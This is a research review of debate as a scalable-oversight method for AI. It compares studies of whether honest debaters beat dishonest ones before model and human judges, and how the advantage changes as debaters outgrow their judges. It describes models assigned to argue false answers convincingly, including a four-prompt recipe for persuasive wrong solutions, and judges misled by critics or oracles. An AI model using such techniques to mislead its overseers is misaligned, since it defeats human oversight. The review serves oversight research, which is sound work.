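To study debating skill, Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with a choice of four drafts. They collected only opening arguments, then sampled 512 pairings of arguments by different debaters, with an equal number from each dataset. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pairing.

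All five debaters had higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one. This advantage was especially large on tasks without a hidden text. The judge could answer many of those questions without help, so a large advantage there doesn't mean that the arguments were informative.

On hidden-text tasks, the advantage grew slightly with aggregate rating, and the judge was more accurate with stronger debaters. On the other tasks, the ratings were close together, the advantage followed no clear trend, and judge accuracy varied little between debaters. The ratings were broadly similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge, except that Gemma did relatively better. The researchers call these results a weakly positive sign for debate and say that Khan and colleagues' stronger trend may not generalise well beyond QuALITY.

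### A small test with calculators

In 2025, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues looked for the same trend using the agent score difference. They took 100 school mathematics problems and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet invent a plausible wrong answer to each. The debaters were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. GPT-4o-mini, also without a calculator, was the only judge.

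The maximum score difference is 2, and 0 means that an AI gains nothing by arguing for the truth. The judge's own opinion, without any arguments, gave 1.24. Debate gave between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and whether the debaters spoke simultaneously. The judge's average probability for the correct answer therefore rose from about 0.81 to about 0.85, a modest gain on problems it could mostly solve alone. Consultancy gave only 0.28 to 0.37, because judges who could question a consultant became easier to mislead.

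Stronger debaters had larger score differences in all four versions of debate, which agrees with Khan and colleagues' results. The evidence is limited because it comes from five debaters and one judge, and because the measures of skill and honesty are not independent in simultaneous debate. The score difference rose even more steeply with skill when the judge read and rated a single argument for one answer, so in this experiment the incentive for truth did not grow only in debate. Consultancy showed no consistent trend with skill.

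### Why the two large studies disagree about the trend

The choice of tasks explains part of the difference in results. A judge who cannot read the story has to rely on the debaters, so a debater who finds better evidence wins more often. On general knowledge or mathematics, the judge can discount a clumsy argument and work out the answer itself, so strong and weak debaters end up with similar ratings. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this explains their flat results on tasks without a hidden text. But they also found only slight growth on hidden-text tasks, including QuALITY, so the studies must have differed in some other way too.

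The two groups also made their debaters persuasive in different ways. Most of Khan and colleagues' debaters used selection or criticism, and the model that later judged the debates scored up to 32 drafts. The DeepMind tournament had one debater of this kind, which was asked to choose the most persuasive of four drafts. Its rating rose, but judges were not significantly more accurate with it. The rest of the DeepMind comparison was between different models. Khan and colleagues' selection process might have produced a clearer trend, especially since the trend weakened when they changed the selecting model.

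The number of rounds is a less convincing explanation. The DeepMind tournament used only opening arguments, which leave no room for rebuttal, so it could not test whether refuting a lie is easier than telling one. However, both groups found that extra rounds did not make their strongest judges more accurate. They checked this only with strong debaters, so rebuttals could still matter more for weaker ones.

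Statistical noise may matter more than any of this. Khan and colleagues ran 40 matches of 582 debates each, for a total of 23,280. The DeepMind tournament had 512 debates in total among five debaters. If each of the ten possible pairs met equally often, that makes about 51 debates per pair across all the tasks, so a debater could win anywhere between 36% and 64% of debates against an evenly matched opponent by chance. Splitting the results by type of task and by side makes them noisier. With only five debaters and a narrow range of ratings, a moderate trend would be hard to see.

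The DeepMind results are therefore weak evidence against growth in the advantage. They do show that the strong trend Khan and colleagues found is not yet a general finding, since it has appeared only on hidden-text questions about short stories. In both studies, debaters did better when arguing for correct answers.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, and newer models have confirmed some of these findings better than others.

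Later studies have also found mixed results on questions without a hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports macro-F1 gains over consultancy of 14 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and 16 points for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge. The same set-up gave no gain for two pairings of smaller models, whose critics had no advantage over the judge. Judges in those pairings also checked the answers for themselves much less often once a critic had spoken. A similar failure could explain why Gemma 7B did no better with debate in 2024. But the 2026 researchers tested only five pairings and warn that their explanation does not apply neatly to debates with assigned sides. Carro and colleagues also found mixed results in 2026 with newer model judges, although debate did help human judges.

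Extra rounds may help when the judge is weak. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the 2026 study. But Kenton and colleagues trained a model through debate that year and found that, with a deliberately weakened judge, an extra round of rebuttal kept the judge more reliable and improved the model's accuracy. The extra round brought no advantage with their standard judge.

Another study, this time with people as the audience, also found that a single AI gains little from arguing for the truth. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Arguing for the truth helped the model only with people who were already very confident in their own answers. When people never learned the correct answers, a model that always argued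 for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that always argued for the right answer. Because people talked with only one AI, these results support the 2024 findings about consultancy but provide little evidence about debate.

None of these newer experiments repeats the tournaments. The 2026 pairings change the judge along with the debater, and Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 for every debate, so neither design can show whether the honest side's advantage grows when debaters become more persuasive and the judge stays the same.

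## Whether the gap comes from truth or from something else

In both 2024 tournaments, debaters did better with the correct answer than with the incorrect one. This may be because truth is easier to argue, but the gap could have other causes. The judge may lean towards the correct answer before the debate starts. Models trained to be honest may be poor at defending answers they would not give themselves. Quotations that a program has checked may settle debates that argument alone would not. Experimenters also choose the questions and the wrong answers, so they may have chosen wrong answers that nobody could defend well.

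### The judge may already know the answer

Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time alone and 68% of the time after reading a debate. The honest side then wins 68% of debates, an advantage of 131 rating points. But the judge's accuracy without debate is already equivalent to an advantage of about 70 points, so the debates added only about 60.

The same subtraction changes how some published results compare.

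| Judge | Right alone | Right after debate | Points alone | Points after debate | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% | −14 | 200 | 214 |
| People, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 63.2% | 70.1% | 94 | 148 | 54 |
| People, technology statements (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | 41.3% | 57.6% | −61 | 53 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, technology statements (same study) | 85.3% | 78.9% | 305 | 230 | −75 |

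Subtracting the starting point moves Claude Sonnet 4 from the largest advantage in the table to a negative one, and the people who judged technology statements from the smallest to the second largest. Prior knowledge can't explain the result in the first row, because that judge was guessing when it had no debate to read.

The subtraction assumes that a given set of arguments shifts the judge's log-odds by the same amount, whatever the judge's initial leaning. The statistical model in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* has this additive form, with one term for the judges' baseline leaning and another for the rhetoric a debater uses.

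The assumption fails if the judge stops using its own knowledge once it has a debate to read. If the judge relies entirely on the transcript, all 131 points come from the debate, and subtracting 70 understates the arguments' effect. Something like this happened in the two model pairings where *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found no benefit. Those judges checked the answers much less often after a critic had spoken.

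The subtraction also fails if the judge knows some answers and guesses the rest. Suppose a judge knows 70 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 30, so it is right 85 times. Debates raise this to 91. The honest side has then won 21 of the 30 questions the judge would have guessed, an advantage of 147 Elo points, but the subtraction gives only 101. An experimenter can avoid this error by asking the judge for a probability on every question before the debates.

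Carro and colleagues came close to this by collecting each judge's answer and confidence beforehand. Small samples remain a problem. If the 60% and the 68% come from separate groups of questions, each group needs nearly 300 questions before the gap reaches two standard errors.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) raises a further objection to comparing a judge's accuracy with and without help. Oversight methods give the judge different amounts of information, and there is no obvious way to adjust for that. A judge in a hidden-text debate receives passages from the story, so some of the 214 points may come from the passages rather than the contest between the debaters.

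### Models may argue badly for answers they reject

The answer key determines which debater is honest, but a capable model usually knows the answer. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the stories. In a self-play test on 400 such questions, the dishonest copy would have defended the answer the model favoured on only about 30. On the rest, it would have argued against the model's own view. The honest debater's advantage could therefore come from sincerity rather than truth, especially since developers train chat models to be honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

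Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied sincerity separately from truth by using questions with no agreed answer. They collected 250 moral scenarios, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student, and 50 contested questions of opinion. They put each question five times to GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped those on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145 questions.

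Before some debates, the researchers asked a model which side it wanted to defend and described a judge whose personality conflicted with the model's belief. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they were given no description of a judge. The side a model chooses may therefore reflect its guess about the judge instead of its belief.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and no assigned personality. All four models earned higher ratings in the simultaneous debates, and won more often as consultants, when they argued for what they believed. The size of the gap did not correspond to debating skill. In the turn-by-turn debates, it was relatively small for both GPT-o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest.

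Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Two of their other findings suggest that the judge may simply have agreed with the debaters' beliefs:

- Across repeated simultaneous debates on the same question, Haiku picked the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. A judge that flipped a coin would score roughly 60% on this measure.
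- GPT-5-chat compared arguments that each model had written for and against its own belief. It rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

If models wrote better arguments for the side that lost more often, the quality of the arguments probably didn't decide the debates. The four models also tended to rank moral rules the same way, for instance putting obeying the law above keeping a promise. Haiku may well have shared those priorities, and so usually already favoured the side the debater believed. The researchers did not measure Haiku's own views, so their results cannot separate this from a real advantage for sincerity. GPT-5-chat may also simply have different tastes from Haiku.

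Haiku was strongly biased towards the second speaker. Each pairing of models produced 290 turn-by-turn debates, and in five of the six pairings Haiku picked the second speaker far more often than the roughly 145 times expected from an unbiased judge. If the honest debater always spoke second, this bias would look like an advantage for truth.

With human judges, the order effect may run the other way. In the detective-story debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 63% of judges were right when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But there were only four stories, two in each speaking order, so the difference may come from the stories.

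Sincerity probably doesn't fully explain the honest side's advantage. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro was equally sincere about its right and wrong answers, yet judges accepted the right ones much more often. That difference must come from correctness or something correlated with it, such as question difficulty.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, no debater had to defend an answer it rejected. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges' F1 scores rose by 21 to 25 points on incorrect answers and by 4 to 7 points on correct ones. Those gains come from catching mistakes that the proposer itself had made and was defending.

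### Debaters that undermine their own case

Concessions can create a large advantage even when most debates contain none. If the dishonest debater concedes in 40 of 100 debates and the other 60 are coin flips, the honest side wins 70. That is an advantage of 147 points, even though being right didn't help the honest side in the contested debates.

Khan and colleagues found that on exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU, debaters struggled to construct a persuasive proof of a wrong answer. They often conceded or pointed out errors they had just put into their own solutions. Rewording the prompts did not stop the concessions. Telling a debater that its answer was wrong, or that it should deceive the judge, made them more likely, so the researchers recommend identical prompts for both sides. Concessions were rare on the QuALITY stories, where debaters can quote a long text in support of either answer.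 This is one reason the researchers chose that dataset, and it means concessions are unlikely to explain their main result.

In a small course project from 2024, GPT-4 behaved the same way on abstract algebra questions. It undermined its assigned answer by default, even with instructions not to deviate from it. A sequence of four prompts almost eliminated the problem:

1. Answer the question.
2. List the mistakes that could lead to the given wrong answer.
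3. Choose one mistake and describe exactly how it would happen.
4. Write out the full wrong solution as a confident student would.

The project ended without running full debates between an honest debater and this more convincing dishonest one, so it left open how much of the honest side's advantage would remain. Its early trials also showed that such measurements can be very sensitive to the wording of the judge's instructions. Changing "think about" to "think thoroughly through" cut GPT-3.5's score from seven correct verdicts out of eight to two.

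### Checkable evidence may do the work

An honest debater can often quote a passage that supports its answer, while a dishonest one must use misleading or irrelevant passages. If a program also confirms the quotations, the judge may be rewarding good evidence more than good argument. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when it saw only the quotations, and 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a feedback survey said they mostly relied on quotations.

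Better quoting may also explain part of the growth in the honest side's advantage. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, while weaker debaters invented more quotations. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's benefit shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence rather than testing claims.

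Khan and colleagues expect any useful form of debate to need checkable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. A model's general knowledge is harder to use as evidence because debaters often have no source to cite for it.

One experiment from 2026 varied how much the judge could check. The experimenter had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, and used them to produce 106 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had access to the descriptions and debated each question three times. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, could not read the descriptions, but it could ask an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model, whether they supported a claim. The oracle could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the share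 of debates that the dishonest side won.

| Questions the judge could ask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8B judge | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Two questions to the oracle raised each judge's failure rate by 7.5 percentage points. The 70B judge gave 30 wrong verdicts in 318 debates, up from six. The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without the oracle but wrong with it, and found two main causes.

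In the first kind of error, the judge checked a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true, and the oracle rejected it. For example, one judge asked whether the text stated that a party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but not whether it was disputed, so the oracle should have answered "not addressed" instead of "no". Errors of this kind made up about 60% of the 70B judge's new errors. In the second kind, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and took the confirmation as a reason to believe the debater's whole case. These made up about 80% of the 8B judge's new errors.

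Manifund's *Testing failure modes of debate style AI control schemes*, a funding proposal for a follow-up, describes the result as a U-shaped accuracy curve, in which a little checking lowers accuracy and a lot raises it. The evidence for the recovery is weak because the test with 20 questions covered only 39 debates. A judge with a 5.3% failure rate would make no errors in 39 debates about one time in eight.

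In the column with no oracle, where no evidence was verified, the honest side won 98% of debates before the larger judge and 81% before the smaller one. Checked evidence is therefore not necessary for a large advantage. But the experimenter did not report how often the judges would have picked the right answer from the wording alone. In the published example, about the effects of a blockade, the correct answer cites a 60% loss of toll revenue and the wrong one gives no figures, so a judge that favours specific answers might have chosen correctly without reading a debate.

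### Clear questions and weak wrong answers

Experimenters need questions with reliable answers, and selecting for them can make truth look easier to defend. Khan and colleagues kept a QuALITY question only if it met five conditions:

- Every reader with unlimited time chose the correct answer.
- Fewer than half of the readers with 45 seconds did.
- All the readers with unlimited time agreed that the question was answerable and unambiguous.
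- Those readers rated the question as needing enough context from the story.
- The question writer's answer matched the readers' majority vote.

The speed test and the choice of the most tempting wrong answer as the alternative both make the questions harder. Requiring unanimity makes them easier, because it removes every question that even one careful reader got wrong, and those are the questions where a dishonest debater would have the best material. The net effect on the honest side's advantage is unknown, but the result applies only to questions that careful readers can settle without disagreement. A supervisor of advanced AI would often face questions on which careful readers disagree.

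The detective-story debates had a stronger wrong answer, because the false suspect in each mystery was the innocent character whom readers had most often accused. Both debaters had the same pool of facts and could not invent any. Averaged over the two speaking orders, judges identified the culprit about 52% of the time, so the honest side had almost no advantage. The honest side used the rhetorical tricks in half of the manipulated debates and the dishonest side used them in the other half, so the tricks don't explain this result. Four stories are too few to show how often tempting wrong answers have this effect.

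Among the judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Even here, the facts may have favoured the truth for judges who paid attention to them, but people who focus on physical evidence may be better at solving mysteries anyway.

### Controls for a sound measurement

Each of these explanations suggests a check that an experimenter can build into the design:

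1. Ask the judge for a probability on every question before the debate, with the same answer options, and report the honest side's win rate next to that starting point.
2. Have each debater defend both answers with identical instructions, and alternate the speaking order within each question.
3. Count the debates in which a debater concedes, and report the results with and without them.
4. Run the same questions with quotations alone and with unverified arguments, to find out what each contributes.
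5. Publish the rules for selecting questions, and take wrong answers from mistakes that people or models really make.
6. Measure what each debater believes outside the debate, and report separately the questions on which it believes the wrong answer.

The last check matters most for separating truth from sincerity, but questions that a model gets wrong are usually harder than the rest. Using two models that disagree about the same question, and having each debate a copy of itself, avoids this problem. Truth favours the copy defending the right answer in both debates, while sincerity favours that copy only if the model believes the right answer, and otherwise favours its opponent.

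Suppose the honest copy wins 76% of the first model's debates, an advantage of 200 points, and 57% of the second model's, an advantage of about 50. If the effects of truth and sincerity add together and the models are otherwise alike, truth contributes 125 points and sincerity 75. If the honest copy won only 40% of the second model's debates, an advantage of about −70, truth would contribute 65 points and sincerity 135.

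## What happens as debaters become stronger than the judge

Developers want debate to work for AI systems that are more capable than the judge, so they need to know what happens to the honest debater advantage as the judge falls further behind. Researchers measure three gaps that are easy to confuse. The skill gap is the difference in persuasiveness between the two debaters, which is zero in self-play. The judge gap is how much more capable the debaters are than the judge. The honest debater advantage is the difference between a debater's results when arguing for the true position and when arguing for the false one.

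The ratings imply that an honest debater loses most of its debates once its opponent's lead in skill exceeds the average of the two debaters' advantages. The effect of the judge gap is harder to work out because that gap can widen either when the debaters improve while the judge stays the same or when a weaker judge replaces a stronger one. The trends found in the 2024 tournaments concern better debaters.

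### Rating the judges as well as the debaters

Neither of the 2024 studies gave the judges ratings. Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and Tegmark at MIT did so in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using 13 language models that each served as both judge and debater.

The set-up follows the 2024 Google DeepMind study and reuses its prompts. Two debaters argued for assigned, opposing answers over three rounds. The same debater always went first, and each saw everything its opponent had already said. The judge then read the transcript and picked an answer without seeing any source text. The experiment used 20 questions from each of four datasets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages), QuALITY, and PrOntoQA (formal logic).

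The judge wins a debate if it picks the correct answer, and the debaters win if it doesn't. Every model therefore gets one rating as a judge, J, and another as a debater, D, with

probability that the judge is right = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

The researchers plotted both ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, since voters may reward a pleasing style. The Arena ratings ran from 1103 for Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o.

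On TruthfulQA, judge ratings rose with general ability while debater ratings stayed flat. QuALITY and PrOntoQA gave similar results. The researchers describe both ratings on BoolQ as mostly flat in the main text, but in the appendix they describe the trends as similar across all the datasets. They had expected flat debater ratings because debate is adversarial. A stronger model argues better for both the right and the wrong answer, so its gains can cancel out.

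They see this as promising for oversight, because a capable judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

### How these ratings relate to the honest side's advantage

A high debater rating here means that judges often get the model's debates wrong, whereas in the 2024 tournaments it meant that the model was persuasive. Each result pairs one judging model with one debating model, which implies that both debaters were copies of the same model. A very persuasive model could still have a low rating if its skill helped the honest copy more than the dishonest one.

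The study does not rate debaters separately for defending correct and incorrect answers. But in self-play the judge is right exactly when the honest debater wins, so J − D is the honest debater advantage, in rating points, for a given debater and judge. If D stays flat as debaters improve, the advantage stays about the same, and if J rises as judges improve, the advantage grows.

This difference doesn't show where the advantage comes from. If a stronger model gained 100 points on both sides, D would stay the same, just as if it had gained nothing on either. The researchers note that models may argue better for some positions whether or not they are true, but leave this problem out of scope. The ratings also don't separate a judge's skill with debates from what it already knows. A more capable judge is more likely to know the truth about a common misconception before the debate, so part of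 the rise on TruthfulQA may not come from debate.

The experimenters also do not report whether the honest debater spoke first in half of the debates, so a judge's bias towards the first or second speaker could have distorted the ratings.

The samples are also small, with 20 questions per dataset, so one more correct verdict raises a judge's accuracy against a given debater by five percentage points. Each debater's rating combines verdicts from 13 judges, but they all judged the same 20 questions, so one unusual question affects every rating.

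### A line with two flat ends

Engels and colleagues model how a rating for a particular task depends on general ability, g:

- if g is at most g₁, the task rating is R₁
- if g is between g₁ and g₂, the task rating is R₁ + α(g − g₁)
- if g is at least g₂, the task rating is R₂

Below g₁, a model cannot do the task, as a toddler cannot play chess. Above g₂, extra ability brings no benefit, as in tic-tac-toe between two perfect players. Between the two, the task rating rises linearly with general ability, and the slope α measures how much of a gain in general ability carries over to the task. Few datasets cover all three stages, so the researchers fit versions with neither, one or both of the flat ends and choose between them using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

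An example with invented numbers shows why, in the model, the judge gap alone cannot predict the honest side's advantage. Suppose the slope is 0.5 for judges and zero for debaters, and that the honest side has a 100-point advantage when the judge and debaters all have a general ability of 1200. The judge is then right 64% of the time. If the debaters improve to 1400, the judge gap grows to 200 points, but the judge's accuracy stays at 64%. If the debaters stay at 1200 and the judge drops to 1000, the gap is also 200 points, but the judge's rating falls by 100 and its accuracy falls to 50%.

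### The 51.7% estimate

The researchers then used their fitted lines to estimate how well a weak trusted model could oversee a much stronger one. They allowed oversight to proceed in steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one that then becomes the next trusted overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the success rates at each step. For each gap in general ability, they tried 1 to 20 steps and kept the number that worked best.

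Debate's estimated success rate is 51.7% at a gap of 400 points, and it falls as the gap grows. At a 400-point gap, Chatbot Arena voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so 51.7% is barely above debate's floor of about 50%.

The 51.7% figure is an honest win rate only if the best plan has one step, in which case the honest side's advantage would be about 12 rating points. If the best plan has two equal steps, the judge would have to be right about 72% of the time in each to reach 51.7% overall, which would mean an advantage of about 163 points.

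The estimate also goes beyond the data. The strongest and weakest models in the study were 274 points apart, so no judge faced debaters 400 points above it. The estimate depends on the fitted lines continuing without flattening. If judges need a minimum level of ability to follow a debate, as the model's lower flat end suggests, the estimate could be wrong for the weakest judges.

### The same debaters before different judges

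Carro and colleagues kept the debaters the same and changed the judge, from recent commercial models to small open ones. The table converts the changes in the judges' accuracy into changes in the honest side's advantage.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Change in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −11 |
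| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −184 |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant, but two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, also became less accurate. This fits the MIT finding that the advantage shrinks as judges get weaker.

The human judges do not fit this pattern. The researchers describe the capability gap as largest for people and the small open models, yet people gained 114 rating points from the same debates in which Gemma lost 184. The people had started at 41.3%, so they had more to gain. A judge far less capable than the debaters overall can still compare two arguments.

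### When the critic is better than the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) measures the gap more narrowly. The proposer and the critic are the same model, and a weaker model judges whether the proposer's solution is correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

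The table shows how often each model solved the problems on its own and how much debate raised the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions) over consultancy.

| Task | Debater and judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
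| Code | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The gap in solving ability doesn't explain which pairings gained from debate. On code, the first two pairings have almost the same gap, 8.5 and 8.7 percentage points, but only one gained. The third has a wider gap and did not gain. The logic pairings have very wide gaps and large gains, but the task was also different.

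Two other conditions did separate the pairings that gained from those that didn't. First, the critic must be better than a judge who sees only the solution at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the weaker Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. In the three pairings that gained, the critic was clearly better, and the judge's final macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's.

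The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the three successful pairings, the judges checked the solution in 91% to 100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but 31% of debates. The figures for Qwen3-4B were 67% and 53%. Neither condition was met in these two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough.

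The size of the gains depends on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy worked better and the stronger Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

The researchers warn that their explanation does not fully apply to debates with assigned sides. In their setup, the critic may agree with the proposer, so a judge can improve simply by adopting the critic's opinion. When copies of one model defend opposite answers, both debaters know the same things and each claims to be right, so the judge must first work out which one to believe.

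### Adding mathematics

Results from the same team have varied with the set-up. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Judges did as well or better when they saw the debaters' answers without any arguments. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible.

In June, the team added mathematics problems to the May experiment, bringing it to eight pairings. *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports gains over consultancy in five of them. The gpt-oss pairing gained on mathematics but not on code, so the same critic can help the same judge on one task but not on another.

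One commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges that accept and reject equally often. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that guesses at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of them, but about 0.40 when it accepts 90%. The team agreed that this was a problem and also reported balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts and the share of incorrect ones that it rejects. A judge that guesses at random scores 50% on this measure, however often it accepts.

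Balanced accuracy converts directly into the honest debater advantage, because the proposer's advantage from being right, in percentage points, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 100. Debate raised that advantage, compared with consultancy, by these amounts:

| Pairing | Code | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | not tested | +28 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | not tested | +26 | not tested |
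| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +29 | not tested | +13 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +2 | not tested | +12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −1 | not tested | +5 |

The two changes for the weakest pairing and the gpt-oss change on code are not significant. These are the three cases in which debate did not help.

Some of debate's gains in mathematics come from comparing it with consultancy, a weak baseline. The gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.750 when it saw a solution with no arguments, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, so debate scored higher than consultancy mostly because consultancy made the judge worse. Qwen3-4B scored 0.625 with no arguments and 0.575 after debate, so it did better without the critic. With the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge did better after debate (0.690) than with the solution alone (0.641).

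The same commenter also questioned whether this was debate, calling it a "scaffolded grader" because the critic does not have to oppose the proposer. The team agreed that its version is not adversarial and said it also plans to train models in the adversarial version.

The judges' dependence on the critic supports the objection. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 0.903 and 0.564 for gpt-oss-20B, and 0.775 and 0.522 for Qwen3-4B. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which accounts for some of the drop. But the team thinks that its judges were probably mostly just accepting the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check the solution for themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in the May transcripts,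 although a judge may carry out the steps of checking and still follow the critic.

If so, a wider gap between critic and judge helps only while the critic is trying to be accurate. A judge who follows a capable critic would also follow a capable liar, and these experiments included no critics that were trying to mislead the judge.

### Questions beyond the judge's ability

Two capable models may sincerely disagree about a question that the judge cannot answer. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took questions from three expert-level sets on which two models gave different answers, at least one of them correct, and had each model defend its answer before a weaker judge. The judge was right 49.2% of the time, so the correct side had essentially no advantage.

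Neither model had to argue against its own view, so the honest debater lacked the advantage it usually gets from sincerity. The questions had also already fooled a strong model. Both differences from the QuALITY experiments would tend to lower the honest side's win rate.

Judges did better, at 62.1%, when the two models could switch answers. In this version, the models look for the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends, and each may then adopt the other's answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and concede that their method is about as vulnerable to a dishonest model as debate is.

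They also prove that this collaboration beats debate when the judge is weak enough, provided that the models' confidence matches how often they are right. The proof assumes that a judge with no ability picks between the two answers at random, and that judges never become less accurate as their ability rises. Under these assumptions, the honest side's advantage shrinks to zero as the judge's ability does, but never becomes negative. The assumptions therefore rule out the more dangerous possibility, in which a dishonest debater learns which mistakes the judge makes and wins more than half of its debates.

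*Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov et al., 2026) also examines where debate stops working.

### Which gap predicts a smaller advantage

None of the experiments that improved the debaters and kept the judge fixed found a clear fall in the honest side's advantage. It grew in Khan and colleagues' tournament, grew slightly on some tasks in Kenton and colleagues' study, and stayed roughly flat in the MIT study. Stronger debaters can leave the advantage unchanged because they get better at both defending their own answer and criticising their opponent's. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise, but are also better critics.

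The advantage is more likely to shrink when the judge gets worse. The debates that helped GPT-5.2 made small models less accurate, and the MIT judge ratings fell as general ability fell on at least three of four datasets. The most useful predictor so far is whether, on the specific task, the honest side can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge, and whether the judge can make use of that.

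The evidence for this predictor is thin. Of the five pairings, the three that gained were the three whose critics had the largest lead over the judge. If the lead were unrelated to the gains, this match would still occur one time in ten. The researchers had also considered other predictors, including the judge's raw ability, which makes a chance match with one of them more likely. Apart from Gemini and Claude, which appear only on the logic puzzles, all the pairings come from two families of open models, and the judge and debater always come from the same developer.

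Experiments with fixed questions may also understate the problem, because stronger AI systems will work on harder questions. People will not become less capable as AI improves, but a person who can follow a debate about a short story may not be able to follow one about a new proof. The judge would then be weaker relative to the task, so the flat debater ratings may not be the relevant result. The 49.2% result on expert questions is consistent with this, but it is a single average, and the study did not vary question difficulty while keeping the judge and debaters the same.

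## What training debaters to win does to the advantage

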